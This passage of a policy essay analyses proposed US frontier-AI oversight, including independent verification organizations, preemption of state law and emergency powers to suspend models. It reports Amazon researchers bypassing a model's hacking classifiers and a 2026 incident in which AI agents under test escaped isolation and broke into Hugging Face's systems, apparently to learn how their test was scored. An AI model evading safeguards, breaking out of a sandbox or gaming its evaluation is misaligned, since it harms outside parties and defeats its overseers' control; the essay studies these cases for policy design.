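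The IVO reports at least every six months and must send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company cannot soften a draft before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any faults, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is enough. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, so that the secretary can consider using a separate emergency power. The public gets a redacted version of the reports.

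The standard is the weakest part of the scheme. An IVO must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion of damage has an expected loss of $200 million, so it would pass easily if its expected benefits were in the billions. The people who benefited might not be those who bore the risk. The bill sets no maximum level of danger, so each IVO would largely decide how to weigh benefits against risk, subject to the under secretary's approval of its plan.

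An unfavorable report would not block a model's release, because a developer does not need an IVO's approval. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for denying access, failing to respond or breaking the developer's own framework, but it doesn't list ignoring an IVO's recommendation as a violation. The under secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Until then, an IVO would check companies but would not certify models the way the FDA approves drugs.

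| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | Developer | Developer | Whatever the developer decides |
| CAISI or UK testing | Nobody with binding power | Government testers, by agreement | Advice to the developer |
| Regulatory market | Government sets outcomes; private regulators choose methods | Private regulator | Penalties from the private regulator |
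| Ball's scheme | Licensed private body | The same body | Loss of protection from some lawsuits |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Developer, above a federal minimum | Outside auditor | Publication and possible fines |
| FRONTIER Act verification | Congress in general terms, IVO in detail | IVO | Publication and pressure; in an emergency, a possible federal order |

### State bills and evaluators inside the company

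Several states have been working on parts of the same problem. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in spring 2026 to increase transparency and accountability for the largest models (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Washington Examiner). The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan) groups SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's similar law.

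California's SB 813 was much closer to Ball's scheme. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the bill would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defense in lawsuits over injury and property damage. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, makes verification compulsory for the biggest companies and protects the verifiers, instead of the developers, from most lawsuits.

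The 2025 version of AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require anyone carrying out an AI audit under a California statute to enroll with a state agency, and would let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct. Enrollment is a weaker check than licensing because the public learns who the auditors are, but the state doesn't vouch for their methods. It would suit a state that expected many kinds of AI audit, such as audits of hiring software, but would offer little protection if the audit concerned biological weapons.

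Some outside evaluators work inside AI companies under voluntary arrangements. These embedded evaluators spend weeks or months at a developer, as staff from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, have done at Anthropic. With the company's agreement, they can see much that testers of the finished product cannot, including a model's private reasoning, versions without the usual refusals, records of internal use and the systems that are supposed to catch misbehavior. This access matters most when a company deploys a model internally, because there may be no finished product to test.

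How much the public learns depends on the evaluator's agreement with the developer. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR saw the material that Anthropic had removed from the public version, so it could judge whether the removals hid anything important. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 that year, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. An embedded evaluator may know more than any government tester and still be unable to warn anyone. The FRONTIER Act would fix this for licensed verifiers by requiring that their reports go to officials and the developer at the same time.

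### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation shows what can happen when a regulator delegates safety checks to the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let private individuals make some safety findings on its behalf, because it cannot employ enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. From 2009 Boeing had a unit whose employees acted for the FAA but reported to Boeing managers. By 2018 the unit had about 1,500 members, and only about 45 FAA staff supervised them.

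Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal stabilizer on the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor. Boeing did not make the change clear to the FAA officials who needed to know, and the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

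Delegation was only part of the failure. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents in Boeing's unit said they had felt undue pressure, which is to be expected when an examiner's manager also wants to sell the aircraft. But the FAA also did not challenge the safety analysis's assumption that pilots would recognize and correct a fault within seconds. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that there might be about 15 more over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash.

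In December 2020 Congress passed a law that kept delegation but reformed it. The FAA must approve the people who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose important details of systems like MCAS. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on the most critical features. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from two sensors. Even after these changes, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers had not replaced four bolts, a manufacturing fault rather than a design fault.

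Boeing changed the software after the early safety assessment, and AI developers likewise change their models constantly. Ball says they update the weights of some models almost weekly. A certificate for one version may mean little a month later, so there is good reason to examine companies continuously, as the IVOs would. The 45 officials supervising 1,500 delegates are also a warning to a government that plans to rely on private verifiers while hiring few experts to supervise them.

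IVOs would be separate organizations, so their staff would not report to the developer's managers. That would address Boeing's conflict of interest, but AI oversight would still lack the detailed standards and the power of refusal that the FAA had. Aviation's standards included a rule that a catastrophic failure should be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody has a comparable standard for AI, or the decades of accident data needed to write one. The FAA could also refuse to certify an aircraft, whereas neither CAISI nor an IVO could refuse a model.

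### Who pays the verifier, and who understands it

An independent verifier may depend financially on the developers it checks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its IVO and would presumably pay it too, since the bill provides no public money for the work. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid the company's debts. An AI verifier might be even more dependent on its clients. Probably fewer than ten companies would meet the bill's test for a very large developer, so an IVO that offended one could lose a large part of its income.

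An experiment in India gives good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. The state of Gujarat required industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a trial covering 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

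The FRONTIER Act takes only a few steps in this direction. It bars annual auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or charging a fee that depends on the result. For IVOs, the bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary. It also tells the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report each year on whether IVOs are independent. Congress could go further by collecting a fee from developers and letting the under secretary assign the verifiers. The bill already charges large developers a registration fee, so this would be a modest extension. It would remove some of the competition that Hadfield, Clark and Ball want, but verifiers that compete for developers' business may do so by being lenient.

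Staffing, as well as money, can cause regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Verifiers need people who understand frontier models, most of whom have worked for a developer, own its shares or may want a job there later. Ball suggests that they could sell their shares, that recent industry employees could be kept off a verifier's board, or that the law could limit their proportion of the staff. Strict rules would leave fewer qualified candidates. A sensible compromise would be to apply stricter rules to the people who sign the findings than to the engineers who run the tests.

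The same shortage affects the government. Officials who can't follow a verifier's methods can't tell a rigorous plan from one that only looks impressive, so the government still needs its own experts, though fewer than it would without private verification. If CAISI repeated a sample of each verifier's work, as the Gujarat regulator did with its auditors, it could catch careless verifiers with a fairly small staff. The bill would let the under secretary order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, but another private organization might carry them out.

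Immunity from lawsuits removes another reason for a verifier to be careful. Under the bill, the victim of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury, and only by proving willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since few organizations would take the job if one mistake could bring claims for billions of dollars. But a negligent verifier would risk only its license and reputation. Capping damages instead of granting immunity would give verifiers some financial reason to be careful without bankrupting them.

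### Constitutional limits on private regulators

The US Constitution limits how far Congress can give public power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. Courts have since accepted private bodies that work under an agency's authority. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund that a private company helps run, because the company advises and administers while the government makes the decisions.

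As written, the FRONTIER Act would probably pass this test, because IVOs examine and recommend, while federal officials license them and decide on any emergency order. It would be more likely to fail if the under secretary required developers to carry out every recommendation, because a private organization would then, in effect, be writing binding rules for companies that had not agreed to them. Letting developers appeal to an official would do much to solve this problem.

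Ball's scheme gives private bodies more power over standards, and he does not want his commission to have broad powers to make rules. Developers join voluntarily, which should answer most of their objections, but victims of misuse would lose a right to sue because of a private body's decision that they never agreed to accept. Legislatures can normally change tort law, but a court might examine a statute more closely if it let a private certifier decide which developers' victims could sue. Giving the commission the final decision on each certificate would make the scheme more likely to survive a legal challenge, though it would also require more of the public expertise that the scheme is meant to make less necessary.

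### Whether federal law should displace state law

The most heated dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter. Congress and the White House had already tried much broader versions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot eliminate state laws by himself, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress can override state laws, so the exact wording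 of a statute matters far more than that of an executive order.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. A critic told the Washington Examiner that this "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The July bill is narrower, barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, rules for users of AI and protections for children, but the July bill sets no end date for the preemption.

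The bill could leave two gaps. Its duties apply only to developers above 10²⁶ operations, but its preemption clause covers anyone who builds an AI model. A state therefore could not require safety audits of a smaller company with a dangerous biological model, and federal law would not require them either. The bill also does not delay preemption, while companies would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, which would close the second gap.

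The industry argues that companies need one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says conflicting requirements are hardest on small businesses. That is a fair worry about AI law in general, but a weak reason to preempt frontier safety laws, which mostly affect very large companies. For example, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Utah's failed HB 286 reserved its strictest requirements for developers earning at least $500 million a year. Schruers's association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

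Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, told the same panel that states can try different approaches and respond sooner. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and those risks are most of what the FRONTIER Act covers. His point about timing is stronger, because several states have passed frontier laws and Congress has passed none.

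On November 19 Trahan published a revised summary that would replace the clause with what she calls "floor preemption". State laws more protective than the federal law would remain in force, and weaker ones would be overridden. If the federal law required companies to report a critical incident within 72 hours, as the July bill does, a state could still require a report within 24 hours, but a state law allowing 15 days, as Utah's bill would have done, would be overridden. By late November Trahan had not released the full text.

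*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They take over in January, when any bill that has not passed must start again. Representative Ted Lieu, who is joining the House Democratic leadership, would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting a testing and auditing bill that sets its own floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

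A federal floor is better than a ceiling while nobody knows what a good standard looks like, because states could still require more if the federal standard were wrong. But somebody has to decide which state laws are "more protective", and many cases will be harder to judge than a reporting deadline. For example, a state might require audits twice as often but have them cover fewer risks. If Congress doesn't specify who decides, the courts will do so case by case over several years. If Congress gives the decision to the under secretary, an administration hostile to state regulation could rule against the states. In February the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to Utah's bill.

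Separating the job of setting standards from the job of checking compliance would reduce the conflict. States could set stricter standards but accept the federal verifier's examination as evidence, so a developer would not have to open its systems to a different auditor for each state. The bill already allows state attorneys general to receive the verifiers' reports. Companies would still face different standards, but they would avoid much of the duplicated work that makes differing state rules expensive.

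## Who may delay a release or shut a model down

A verifier who finds that a frontier model is dangerous can only report the danger, so someone else needs the power to stop the model. Release authority is the power to permit, delay or forbid a model's release outside its developer. It comes in two forms. Under prior approval, a product stays off the market until an official licenses it, as with new medicines in the United States. Under an emergency stop, a company may sell its product unless an official halts the sale, as with most packaged food there.

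Prior approval and emergency stops put the burden of proof on different people. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe and effective, while a food regulator has to find something wrong with a product, so unclear evidence keeps a drug off the market but leaves food on sale. Prior approval can catch a danger that nobody has noticed yet, but it delays harmless products too. AI developers would face this delay repeatedly because they change their models so often, and a licensing law would have to define which changes need a new license. An emergency stop imposes no burden until someone uses it, but officials have to learn of the danger in time, and an order to stop will not reach copies of a model whose weights have already been published.

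A government needs a broader shutdown power to stop a model that its developer is still testing or using internally. The US federal government had no statute written for delaying releases or shutting models down in June 2026, when officials wanted a model off the market within hours.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to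 defeat these safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic published a set of policy proposals called the Advanced AI Framework the day after the launch, two days before the government blocked Anthropic's model. The proposals would give governments legal authority to block dangerous deployments, with fines linked to a company's global revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

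Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on Thursday, June 11. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, relaying a Politico report, quotes a source who said the administration had asked Amazon for its opinion.

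On Friday senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, met to decide what to do. Dario Amodei then joined three calls with them and argued that Amazon had found a narrow weakness, not a universal jailbreak, which is a technique that unlocks most of what a model's safeguards are meant to block. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the model down, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. The two sides did not agree, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

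The order required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick had in effect created an emergency stop by imposing a licensing requirement overnight on products already on sale.

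Officials, some of them anonymous, gave several reasons for the order. They believed that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In his letter, Lutnick raised the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cited a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique. Officials also blamed Anthropic's behavior. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official complained of the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities. Another official told reporters that the order came only "after begging them for hours to work with us".

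According to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter cited laws about military intelligence but no facts to show why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic described the evidence it had received by that evening as verbal. Nobody has explained publicly why officials suspected a Chinese group.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of it. The company tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated. A spokesperson said that officials had never mentioned Chinese access in their conversations and that Anthropic blocks its products inside China. The two sides also disagree about how quickly Amodei came to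 the phone.

The order's legal basis was also disputed. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that, according to an expert quoted by The Straits Times, the Commerce Department had never used before. Other export specialists pointed out that Anthropic does not ship its models abroad. Customers reach them over the internet, and the export rules do not control remote access. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the order ended before any court ruled on this argument.

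More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on June 14 asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 26 officials let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. They withdrew the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to provide staff and computing power for government testing, and to report malicious activity.

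Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But its claims are specific enough for a rival to check, and the cybersecurity experts supported it. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, which tested the safeguards before and after the change, agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. The government may have had intelligence that it could not share, so its fears may have been justified. Either way, the procedure was poor. The government used a doubtful reading of an export law to stop a product with hundreds of millions of users, without giving the company its evidence in writing.

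The episode also gave officials more influence over companies that had received no order, because those companies had just seen a rival lose its best product for almost three weeks. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

### Five ways to arrange the power

On June 2, a week before Fable 5 came out, the president signed the executive order that created the voluntary 30-day pathway. Two bills in Congress and a draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would create a power to stop a model. The European Commission already has such a power. The table compares all of these arrangements except the AI Kill Switch Act.

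| Arrangement | Who decides | Trigger | Proof | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | Developer | Developer offers a model for examination before release | None | 30 days of early access | None needed, since officials cannot forbid the release |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" from developing, releasing or internally using a model | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding of fact | Takes effect as soon as the company receives the order | Department hearing within 30 days of a request; court only after a final order |
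| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or severe injuries | Enough to persuade the judge | As fast as the department can prepare a case and the judge can hear it | The judge examines the evidence before any suspension |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Usually an investigation or evaluation | Probably weeks or months | EU courts |

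The fifth arrangement is Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. Homeland Security includes the federal agency that helps victims of cyberattacks, so it might hear early from a company whose systems an AI agent had entered. Staff at the Commerce Department's CAISI know far more about the models, but the department also promotes American industry, and its current secretary wants a public fund to own shares in AI companies. Homeland Security would have less reason to protect a developer's share price, though it would probably need CAISI's help to judge how dangerous a model was.

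#### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, in the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, has by far the most detailed procedure. The commerce secretary could order a company to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any model above the bill's computing threshold. A partial order could, for example, cut off one group of users or require a particular safeguard. The order would also cover altered versions of the model and, unless it said otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade the order by renaming the system. A company that disobeyed would risk a fine of $10 million a day, and a person who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for ten years.

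The secretary would first issue a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it. After receiving the order, the developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and must show the developer the information behind the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed if new findings support it.

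Under the bill, no judge can review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The secretary who issued the order, or someone the secretary chose, may hold the departmental hearing. The Fable 5 suspension lasted 18 days, so the government could have imposed all of it under this bill without a judge reviewing the evidence. Anthropic would still have been better off than it was, because it would have had a written description of the danger and a list of the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would have had a copy within three days.

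The bill also makes this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent another improvised order in some cases, but it leaves a loophole. Officials who claimed only that a foreign army might find a model useful could still try to restrict it under export law. Their order would then be subject to fewer safeguards, even though the danger they alleged was smaller. Congress could close the loophole by covering any order that takes a model off the market for safety or security reasons.

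The bill's July text would probably let states shut down a dangerous model after release, as proposed in California, because its preemption clause does not mention emergency stops. It would probably bar states from requiring a license for new models, however, because the auditing part of the clause covers any approval that a state requires before release.

#### Anthropic's draft and the judge

In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes a company spokesperson describing the bill as an expression of the Advanced AI Framework. Under the bill, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models, and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington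 to suspend the model, and no other federal agency or official could do so, Business Today reported.

The draft's figures of $1 billion and 50 casualties match those in the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophic risk, but the draft covers fewer sources of danger. It counts only cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control, whereas the FRONTIER Act also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The larger difference is who judges the danger. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

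There is reason to be cautious about the draft, because Anthropic had just lost its main product to a government order and had a clear interest in making such orders harder to get. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the $1 billion and 50-person requirements are high. But Anthropic had asked for a government blocking power before the suspension, and even on June 12 it maintained that such a power should exist under a fair statute, so its proposal should be judged on its merits. The Senate may instead prefer a separate bill on catastrophic risk drafted by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

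#### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A company that refuses the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026.

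The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model for itself. Before requesting a measure, it may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This lets a company fix a fault without losing the product, as Anthropic eventually did in Washington, but it is poorly suited to an urgent danger. The Commission's power is also limited to the European market. It could withdraw a model from European customers, but the developer could keep using it in California.

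The EU can act without meeting a threshold such as $1 billion or 50 casualties, and it can also act when a developer has failed to meet its legal duties. For models already on sale, its power is therefore broader than the power in either American bill. None of the five arrangements requires a license for each new model. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it would require a large developer to register each year and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model, but officials could not refuse a company that had filed an honest statement and paid.

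### The Hugging Face breach as a test

From July 11 to July 13, 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers to download. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible. They had been taking a cybersecurity test that involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The nonprofit METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

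The executive order would not have helped, because it concerns models approaching release, and these agents attacked another company during a test. Even if OpenAI had already given officials a copy of the model, examining it would not have let them see or stop the company's own agents.

The FRONTIER Act would have covered the model, because the bill's emergency power extends to development and internal use. Its list of dangers includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The secretary would still have needed to find a foreseeable and material risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The attack may have caused far less damage than that, but the test concerns risk. Many companies build products from files on Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered those files could do great harm elsewhere.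 A secretary could make a reasonable case on that basis, though a developer could reply that the agents had shown no sign of trying to alter anything.

Timing was a bigger problem, because an emergency order has to name the developer and the model, and OpenAI did not establish that its agents were involved until a week after the attack had ended. The bill would then have given the company 72 hours, until July 23, to report the incident. At that point the secretary could have suspended further tests with the same model, but it would have been too late to interrupt the attack. The bill also lets victims report incidents, and Hugging Face could have done so by July 16, but its report would have led to an order only if Hugging Face had identified whose agents they were.

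Anthropic's draft covers the same two dangers, so it could also have applied to the model. Around July 23, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge that there was still an imminent risk of a billion-dollar loss, even though the attack was over and OpenAI had moved to contain the agents. OpenAI's lawyers would surely have argued that the danger had passed. The judge might have agreed, or might have asked what would prevent the next test from ending the same way.

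The Homeland Security kill switch in Lieu's bill would not have applied to the breach if it covered only models available to the public. If it also covered models being tested, the department would have had the same timing problem as Commerce.

The Commission could not have acted in July, since its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. It probably could not act today either, because the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could ask questions about related models that OpenAI sells in Europe, but it could hardly order the withdrawal of a model that had never been on the market.

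The powers in the FRONTIER Act were clearly broad enough to stop further use of the model, and those in Anthropic's draft probably were too. A power over releases alone would have been useless. But no official's order could have ended the attack, because nobody with the power to stop the agents knew that they were attacking. Those running the test at OpenAI were best placed to notice. A law requiring them to watch their agents closely and cut off outside connections would have done more good than a faster kill switch. This is a reason to combine shutdown powers with the continuous monitoring that the FRONTIER Act expects of IVOs.

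### A judge's approval or an official's speed

American safety law already uses both approaches in the rival bills. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out of the affected area at once, and the company may contest the order afterward. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory can warn the workers and the employer, but the Labor Department has to ask a federal judge to stop the work.

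The strongest reason to involve a judge is that officials have to show their evidence to someone who does not work for them. In the Fable 5 case, a judge could have asked to see the Amazon report, and Anthropic could have shown that weaker models found the same flaws. Officials would then have had to explain why they suspended Fable 5 but left those models on sale. A judge would also have made it harder to use safety as a pretext. Earlier in the year, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. There is no public evidence that this dispute caused the June order, but an independent ruling would have reassured people who suspected it had.

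The case for letting an official act alone rests on speed and expertise. AI agents can do in minutes what takes a human attacker days, and few judges know how to tell a narrow jailbreak from a universal one. Some of the evidence may also be classified. These difficulties are real, but courts have ways of dealing with them. Federal judges already examine classified evidence in private, and CAISI's testers could explain a jailbreak to a judge who did not understand it.

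Judges can also act faster than this argument implies. A federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. In June, officials spent roughly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 before ordering it to. They could have put the evidence to a judge in that time. Preparing a case that could survive questioning would have taken the longest, but if a government cannot do that in a day, it may not know enough to justify an order lasting weeks.

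In some emergencies, even a few hours will still be too long. A developer might report that its agents are inside a power grid's control systems but refuse to shut them down because doing so would ruin an expensive training run. The commerce secretary should not have to find a judge before acting. Surveillance law offers a compromise. The attorney general may approve an emergency wiretap of a suspected foreign agent, but must apply to a special court within seven days, and the surveillance has to stop if the court refuses.

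An AI law could work the same way. The secretary's order would take effect at once, the company would receive the evidence within a day or two, and the order would expire after a week unless a judge extended it. Letting the official act first is safer because a shutdown can be reversed, as it was when users of Fable 5 regained access after 19 days, while an epidemic can't. But that reasoning would justify almost any order if nobody checked whether the danger was real, so a judge has to review the order soon. The FRONTIER Act allows 45 days without court review, which is too long for a product that may be out of date within months. Anthropic's draft gets the judge's role right but would be safer if it let officials act without a judge for the first few days.

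The kind of court review matters as well as its timing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A judge who thought the secretary was probably wrong would still have to uphold an order that was properly reasoned and supported by some evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would decide whether to order the suspension at all. This gives the company more protection and makes the outcome depend more on how well the judge understands the technology.

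### Whether harm can be imminent before it happens

Both American proposals depend on the word "imminent", and a strict reading of it could make either useless. If a danger counts as imminent only when an attack is about to begin, officials will rarely know in time, just as the government had no warning about the Hugging Face agents.

The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem through its definitions. It defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. A present risk therefore qualifies even if the harm is not close. A model that could give a terrorist serious help with a biological weapon might qualify as soon as its developer finished training it, even if no one had tried to use it that way.

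The bill does not define how large a risk must be to count as "material", and every very capable model carries some foreseeable risk of a disaster. Depending on how cautious the secretary was, they could find that almost any new model met the test or that none did. If the secretary routinely stopped new models on release day until their developers had made changes, the emergency power would become a form of licensing, without the clear standards and deadlines of a licensing law.

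Anthropic's draft could instead leave dangerous agents running, depending on how judges read it. Suppose officials estimate that a group of agents has a 10 percent chance of causing $5 billion of damage in the coming week. A judge who thinks the draft requires a real risk of damage above $1 billion would allow a shutdown, but one who thinks such damage must be likely would let the agents keep running. The bill could prevent this by specifying that a substantial chance of catastrophe is enough.

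The Mine Act of 1977 has a more useful definition of imminent danger. Under the Act, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can remove it. A cracked roof support is an imminent danger if the roof might fall before a crew can repair the support, even if the roof ends up holding for another month.

Applied to AI, this definition would treat different kinds of release differently. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off within minutes, as Anthropic showed, so officials can wait for fairly good evidence. Published weights can never be taken back, so the last chance to prevent harm from a dangerous model is the day before publication, even if the first attack is a year away, and a law should allow an order then. A model under test falls in between, because its developer can stop it easily but only if somebody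 is watching it.

Officials would also need a way to judge evidence consistently. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it has proposed four criteria:

1. How much the technique lets people do beyond what other available tools allow.
2. How many different harmful tasks it unlocks.
3. How little effort an attacker needs to use it.
4. How easily people can find it.

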